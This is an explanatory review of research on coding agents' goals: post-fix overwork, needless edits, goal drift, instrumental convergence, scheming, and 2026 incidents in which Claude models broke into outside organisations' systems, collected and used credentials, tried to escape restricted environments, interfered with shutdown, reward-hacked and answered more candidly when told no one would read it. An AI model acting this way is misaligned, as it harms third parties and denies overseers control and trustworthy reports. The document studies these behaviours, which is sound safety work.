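Coding agents often keep working on a bug after they have fixed it. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In the successful attempts of two open models, between 35% and 60% of the steps typically came after the code was first correct. The figure was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. About half or more of the extra steps were checks, such as running tests. In 1% to 8% of the attempts that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted faulty code.

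These steps were useless only in hindsight, because the agent could not see the hidden tests. Passing its own test does not guarantee that an agent's work will pass the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues found that when agents built on a stage that had failed, only a quarter of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

*Done, But Still Working* examines how much work an agent does after its tests first pass and what that work achieves. In attempts where a test run passed, Qwen3.6-27B in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold ran 18 more commands after the first pass, which made up 42% of the cost of those attempts. In at least 80% of them, it submitted the same code it had at the first pass. When the same model used the SWE-agent scaffold, 66% of the cost came after the first pass, but some of this work was useful. It corrected 24 faulty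 fixes and broke 3 correct ones. If training rewards only success, even a small chance of finding a mistake can justify a lot of checking.

The researchers also tried to make the model stop by replacing the standard prompt's advice on testing edge cases with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed, but this reduced the cost by only 8.4%. In a separate experiment, they asked the model at its first passing test run whether it would submit now. It agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and otherwise mostly ignored the question and ran another check. This looks like habit, since an agent weighing the value of another test could have answered the question.

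However, poor judgment could explain part of it. The researchers showed the bug report, the code and the passing test to a fresh copy of the model, which had no long trajectory behind it. The copy recommended further work on 160 of 272 fixes that were already correct, so d, the chance of recognising a useless test, was only about 41%.

Fine-tuning worked better than instructions, which had barely any effect. After training on its own attempts, cut off where the same code had passed twice, the model stopped earlier on new tasks. Over six training runs, its costs fell by an average of 30%. The share of bugs it solved also fell by 1.2 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Training on the same attempts without the examples of stopping did not reduce costs. The model could therefore unlearn the extra checking from a few hundred examples.

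Rerunning an unchanged test on unchanged code is more clearly useless, unless the test's results vary at random. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents doing this after clear results. Depending on the model and scaffold, between 23 and 107 tasks had at least six repeated runs, but some of these runs were attempts to find the right command to start the tests. In an example from *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026), the user told the agent to run one test file once. All 38 tests passed, and the agent ran the file again, though neither the task nor the instruction gave it a reason to. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

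### Bugs that are already gone

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) made the whole repair unnecessary by applying the official fix before the agent started, but still gave the agent the original bug report. Each model had 50 runs and edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 had the lowest rate.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases in a similar test. With the ordinary bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 60.5% of the time, but only 36.5% when the prompt explicitly told it to edit the code. A prompt that offered a choice between fixing the code and leaving it alone reduced needless edits but also led agents to leave faulty code unfixed.

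The agents could evidently check whether a bug still existed when asked. Without that prompt, they often edited the code simply because they had received a bug report, as one would expect of a habit. Obedience would have the same effect, because a person who reports a bug is normally asking for a change. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents responded to a mistaken complaint about working code with an unnecessary edit in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. Having the agents record their claims about the code before replying reduced this to between 23% and 50%.

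Changing the request partway through a task would test whether an agent treats a single item on its list as a subgoal. In the calendar repair, the agent's fifth item was to correct the faulty comparison in the module that sends reminders. Suppose the user writes, halfway through, that the project is about to delete this module. We would expect the agent to remove the item or ask about it if the item is a subgoal, and to repair the reminders anyway if the agent finishes lists out of habit. Other runs could include a message of the same length about deleting an unrelated module. If the agent skips the reminder repair in those runs too, the interruption made it lose track of the item.

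### When the result is out of reach

A step also becomes useless when it can no longer succeed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks that were blocked by something outside the models' control, such as a source folder they had no permission to change. The agents typically had enough evidence of the obstacle by their seventh or eighth step. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

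The researchers repeated the tasks, this time giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and telling them to use it for obstacles of this kind. The average number of further calls fell to 17.5, and only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. Without the tool, agents could already stop by submitting their work and marking it as unverified, but many did so only after dozens of further attempts. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached the limit even without the tool, while the share of Kimi K2.5 runs that reached it fell by 73 percentage points with the tool and instruction.

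Most of these agents stopped much sooner when they could file a report, which suggests that they had been trying to finish the assignment and accepted another way of finishing it. An agent that valued the repair for its own sake would have had little reason to stop sooner. The instruction that came with the tool may also explain the change, since an agent may hand over a task because it was told to, whatever had kept it working before.

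## What subgoals within a task imply about goals beyond it

In the experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, agents gave up on blocked repairs much sooner when they could hand the problem to a person. Most useful agents need persistence within a task, meaning continued effort at the assigned work, but people easily confuse it with two more worrying things.

An agent could cause side effects outside the bounds of its task while the task is running. For example, an agent repairing a calendar might delete another project's files to free disk space for its tests. An agent could also have a goal that outlasts the task and still affects what it does after it submits its work, or in a later, unrelated job. Such an agent might leave a program running to undo any future change to the calendar's date function. Side effects usually leave traces in the trajectory, but a lasting goal may leave none until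 the agent has a chance to act on it.

### Means that serve many goals

The argument for concern begins with an agent's general skill of noticing what it lacks and getting it. An agent that has learned this can apply it to a missing package, a password or a larger budget. Many goals require the same few means, such as access and resources. An agent needs these more often in long tasks, and outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior completed the task.

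Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents with very different goals would adopt similar intermediate aims, and Bostrom set this out as the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the usual list of these aims, which includes self-preservation, keeping present goals, improving abilities and acquiring resources.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another and a reward for being in each. The power of a state s is

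POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E [ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. E is the average over many possible reward functions. Power is therefore roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect from its best course of action before anyone had settled which states earn reward.

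Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to a second one and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The theorem applies to agents that always choose the best policy, in environments with a certain symmetry. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some more, then most reward functions favour the first action. Shutdown is often the action with fewer options because it leaves the agent with a single outcome. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one final state, staying on gives the agent a choice of nine, and all ten rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Shutdown is then the best outcome only one time in ten.

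But developers do not choose rewards at random. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent goes to the side with fewer options if the only reward is there. A coding agent earns the same reward in any final state where the hidden tests pass. It would miss that reward if it were shut down halfway through a repair, but staying on after submitting its work would earn it nothing more. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that models have sometimes interfered with a shutdown in the middle of a task.

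*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that the instrumental convergence thesis contains an important truth, but notes that such theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards. It argues that convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the thesis in a form strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.

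A much weaker version is enough to explain side effects. If a password would help with a particular job, an agent may look for it during that job, whether or not most other goals would favour doing so.

### Goals within and beyond the episode

None of this gives the agent a goal that outlasts the task. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes within-episode goals, which concern only results inside the training episode, from beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens later. An agent that wants the calendar's tests to pass when it submits has a within-episode goal. If it wants the calendar to be correct next year, it has a reason to care who will be able to edit the code by then. It may also have a reason to do well in training in order to keep that goal, which is the behaviour Carlsmith calls scheming.

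There are arguments on both sides about whether training would produce such goals. A model might learn to value working code without learning a time limit on that goal, because the goal earns the same reward in training with or without the limit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can leave a substitute goal in place if pursuing it rarely lowers the agent's reward. A model that understood its training could also perform well in order to serve a distant goal, and reward would then strengthen that goal along with everything else behind the good performance.

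However, pursuing a goal beyond the episode takes effort away from earning the reward. An agent that uses part of its budget to make the calendar easier to maintain next year has less left for the tests that decide its score, and training discourages this whenever it lowers the score. An agent with a distant goal also needs an extra step of reasoning ("I should do well now because it will help later") that an agent that simply wants the tests to pass can skip. Developers can also set tasks in which the present and later results conflict, and reward only the present one.

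Plans and self-written tests are little evidence of whether an agent has goals beyond its task. They are evidence of how well it finds ways to reach a goal, but an agent can plan well for a goal that ends in ten minutes. The Sokoban agent, for example, planned several moves ahead with no goal beyond the puzzle.

A within-episode goal can still be harmful. The episode may last as long as the task, and an agent can do a great deal of damage during a long task even if it has no goals beyond it.

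### Whether subgoals restrain one another

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argue that instrumental goals are a safer kind of goal than final ones. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a cake, and who doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the baker has to go out for cocoa first, the oven, eggs and milk must survive the trip because they are needed for the rest of the plan. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with limits even if nobody states them.

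According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an event's instrumental value depends on what happens afterward, but its terminal value does not. An agent that reproduces a bug only in order to fix it loses the benefit of reproducing it if it corrupts the code along the way.

Agents sometimes take steps in the wrong order or make their own task impossible. The spreadsheet agent in Ma and colleagues' study began its repair too early, and the models in the simulated kitchen tended to put the mug down before heating it. In one of the 2026 incidents that Anthropic investigated, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed a network setting and accidentally cut off the machine it was supposed to reach, so it could no longer complete the task.

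In each case the agent pursued one step at the expense of others. If the step had become an end in itself, as collecting keys perhaps did for Langosco and colleagues' agent, the distinction between instrumental and final goals would still hold, but the step would be a final goal rather than a subgoal. Poor foresight is a likelier explanation in these three cases, because the kitchen models nearly stopped putting the mug down when the goal no longer required it, and the Opus model tried to end its task when it identified what had happened. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore still holds, but the restraint it describes depends on how well an agent can work out what the rest of its plan requires.

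That restraint also covers only what the plan needs. The baker has a reason to protect the oven, but no reason to leave the neighbour's cocoa alone. An agent that treats its steps as subgoals should take care of the calendar's code while working on it, but may still overwrite a stranger's files if they are in the way. Protection for other people's property has to come from the agent's final goals or from limits on what it can access.

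### Having an ability and using it

An agent can know how to do something and not bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has for the goal it has been given. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R₀]) / (max E[R_c] − E[R₀])

where E[R_π] is the average score that the model achieves, E[R₀] is the score from random actions, and max E[R_c] is the best average score possible with the model's level of ability. A weak model that does its best gets a 1, and so does a strong one.

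In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The model could measure as often as it liked. To estimate its ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. Two random blocks average 15 cm in total. Suppose full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its real towers average 16.4 cm. The model then gains 1.4 cm over random choice, out of the 2 cm its ability allows, so its goal-directedness is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7.

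Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all from early 2025 or before. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one trajectory, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Measuring each block four times would have halved the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

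The models ranked in much the same order for goal-directedness on different tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. These results suggest that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model, separate from its ability.

Everitt and colleagues warn that weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring over and over, so a count of measurements, like a count of self-written tests, cannot separate habit from deliberate effort. The score also assumes that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on the whole job, which is plausible but may not always be true.

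A model can have the goal and still make wrong moves. Arghal and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's moves with the map of the grid that their probe had reconstructed from the model's activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. A mistaken picture of the grid could explain many of these errors, but chance alone would produce a fairly high figure, as with the moves towards the key.

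Both studies measured how agents pursued an assigned goal. An agent that scores higher on Everitt and colleagues' measure should check its work more carefully when checking helps, and may be more willing to use improper means. The score doesn't indicate whether the agent also has another goal.

### Drift from the assigned goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents return to their main goal after pursuing a temporary one. The agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions were to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. Once the fund passed a set threshold, the agent was supposed to notice, buy shares in low-emission companies and sell the others.

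The researchers measured two kinds of drift. Drift through action is φ_b − φ_e. Here φ_b is the share of available money that an agent puts into low-emission companies without a prior profit phase, and φ_e is the share it puts there after one. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio still in high-emission companies. Negative values count as zero in both measures.

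Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs with a profit phase, even when that phase lasted 64 rounds. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase for all four models, and the agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. They often bought the right new shares but kept the old ones, despite explicit instructions to sell them.

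To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another version, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies. An agent has no reason to value random strings, so it can evidently continue a pattern in its context window without having a goal that the pattern serves. However, most of the correlations between this result and the original drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

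In their replication with newer models, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a measure that lets an agent recover:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_right − B_wrong) / B_total

If 70% of the money is in shares that fit the goal and 30% is in shares that do not, the drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Under pressure from news reports and messages to abandon the assigned goal, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

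The result changed when the researchers had newer models take over from the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted the drift consistently across the settings. After GPT-4o mini had carried out a long temporary phase, most models recognised that the goal had changed and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

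In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions halfway through a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, while the same model with reasoning mostly adopted the new one. Keeping to the old goal is better explained by the model failing to notice the change, or following the pattern of its earlier actions, than by it valuing that goal for its own sake. If it had come to value the goal that way, reasoning should not have made it switch so easily.

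Coding agents also drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents on multi-step programming tasks with a constraint that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security. The study identified three likely influences on whether an agent later broke the constraint: how well the constraint agreed with the model's own values, pressure to break it, and how much context had accumulated.

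In these experiments, the patterns agents carried forward came largely from text in their context window. This is somewhat reassuring about goals beyond the task, since a new task usually starts with an empty context window. Agents that save notes are an exception, because a note can carry a pattern into the next session. Menon and colleagues also point out that an agent that resists drift would be better at holding on to a harmful goal.

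### Power-seeking answers during reinforcement learning

If rewarding models for results teaches them to seek power as a means to other goals, signs of power-seeking should become more common during reinforcement learning. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues (2025), gives a model 76 scenarios that invite strategies such as hacking, copying itself or deceiving its overseers. A second model judges whether the first model's answer contains reasoning of this kind.

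In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. Its reinforcement learning used answers that can be checked automatically, as the training of coding agents does.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with a flagged answer, of 76 | Share |
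|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. Between the first stage and the final model, 13 scenarios went from flagged to unflagged and 3 went the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 50. The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

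The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the change. Two judge models agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at step 200. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned for longer, this limit may have cut off more of their answers before they reached a strategy.

Alparslan and colleagues scored written answers to invented scenarios, so their results do not show what the model would do with real tools. But they do count against the prediction that more reward for correct results leads steadily to more interest in power. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may find access or resources useful much less often than an agent that works for hours on a live computer.

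### The incidents of 2026

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The company had told the models they were in a hacking exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. It also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

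The incidents included a clear case of convergent means. Claude Mythos 5 sought access and money, both standard examples in the theory, because they would help it finish an ordinary test exercise. Its plan required an account with an outside service, and it spent much of the run trying to get one. It briefly looked for money to pay for one of the steps, and when that failed, it found a free alternative. Later it collected login credentials and used them.

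Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown each piece of output from the run separately judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions, and it had mostly explained the signs away as part of a simulation.

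The researchers then replayed parts of the trajectories with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent item in its context window, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder's effect faded much as the influence of a written plan did, but faster, and the other models showed the same pattern.

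Clear limits made Claude Opus 4.7 less likely to keep interacting with a real company's system. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It continued the interaction in 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and in none when an operator's message prohibited the interaction.

An internal research model behaved much like the agents in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' study. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. When replays started later, after it had spent a long time reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times in the original run,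 but a fault in the scaffold stopped it.

These results suggest that Mythos 5 pursued subgoals skilfully but failed to reconsider, as if by habit. It planned a long series of intermediate steps, then gave its own recent activity more weight than an instruction it would have obeyed a few turns earlier. Classifying this behaviour as only a subgoal or only a habit would leave out part of the problem.

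Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no concealment of the models' actions. The models' statements were less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note its operators would not read.

It is also hard to show from these runs that a model has no lasting goals. The runs that Anthropic describes in detail ended because the model ran out of time, tokens or access, or because it stood down, so they contain little evidence about what a model does after it succeeds.

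Anthropic then tested eight models in simulations. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside its stated scope. In another, the agent could complete a programming or data task only by breaking out of its restricted environment.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
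| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The program that ran these simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In the simulated hacking exercise, the models caused severe harm only when they correctly regarded the situation as fake in some way.

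In a third simulation, none of the eight models attacked an outside service, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained that version on tasks that encourage reward hacking. Learning to pass a test instead of doing the task may therefore be a better warning sign of out-of-bounds behaviour than planning or careful checking.

Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic builds tasks with a legitimate obstacle and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It continued training an earlier version of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

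### What a direct study would look for

A more direct test would measure how the same agents plan, keep lists and test their work, and whether they pursue anything outside the assignment. The hypotheses predict different results for such a test. It would need tasks with a tempting but forbidden route, and a period after each task when the agent still had access and budget left.

| Situation | Plans and tests are subgoals of the task | Plans and tests are work habits | The agent also has a goal beyond the task |
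|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted route is available and easy | Few side effects | Side effects where a routine happens to touch something it shouldn't | Side effects that serve the same end on different tasks |
| Only a forbidden route would succeed | Agents that adapt their steps well find it more often, and use it unless something restrains them | Finding it has little to do with how often the agent plans or tests | The agent uses it more when it also serves the lasting goal |
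| The task is finished, but access remains | The agent stops | Routine tidying or checking may continue, in no particular direction | The agent uses the access for the lasting goal |

The study should use S, the difference between how often an agent takes a step when it helps and when it doesn't, instead of counting plans and tests. If the steps are subgoals, agents with a high S should be better at finding forbidden routes, since both depend on seeing what a step would achieve. But a high S should not predict what an agent does after the task is finished. A positive correlation between the two would be evidence that skill at pursuing subgoals develops together with lasting goals.

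A comparison would have to hold ability constant, because stronger models may both plan better and find more ways around an obstacle. One method is to compare the same model with and without permission to plan. Comparing different models would require many of them. Across the eight models that Anthropic tested, even its two measures of out-of-bounds behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.80.

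Detecting rare behaviour also requires many runs. If a lasting goal affected one run in a thousand, an experimenter would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing its effect at least once. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incident as serious as the four. Such a search can find side effects, but it would miss a goal that an agent had not yet acted on. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with hidden goals could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, if that served them. Experimenters would therefore need to examine the model's internal activity as well as its actions.
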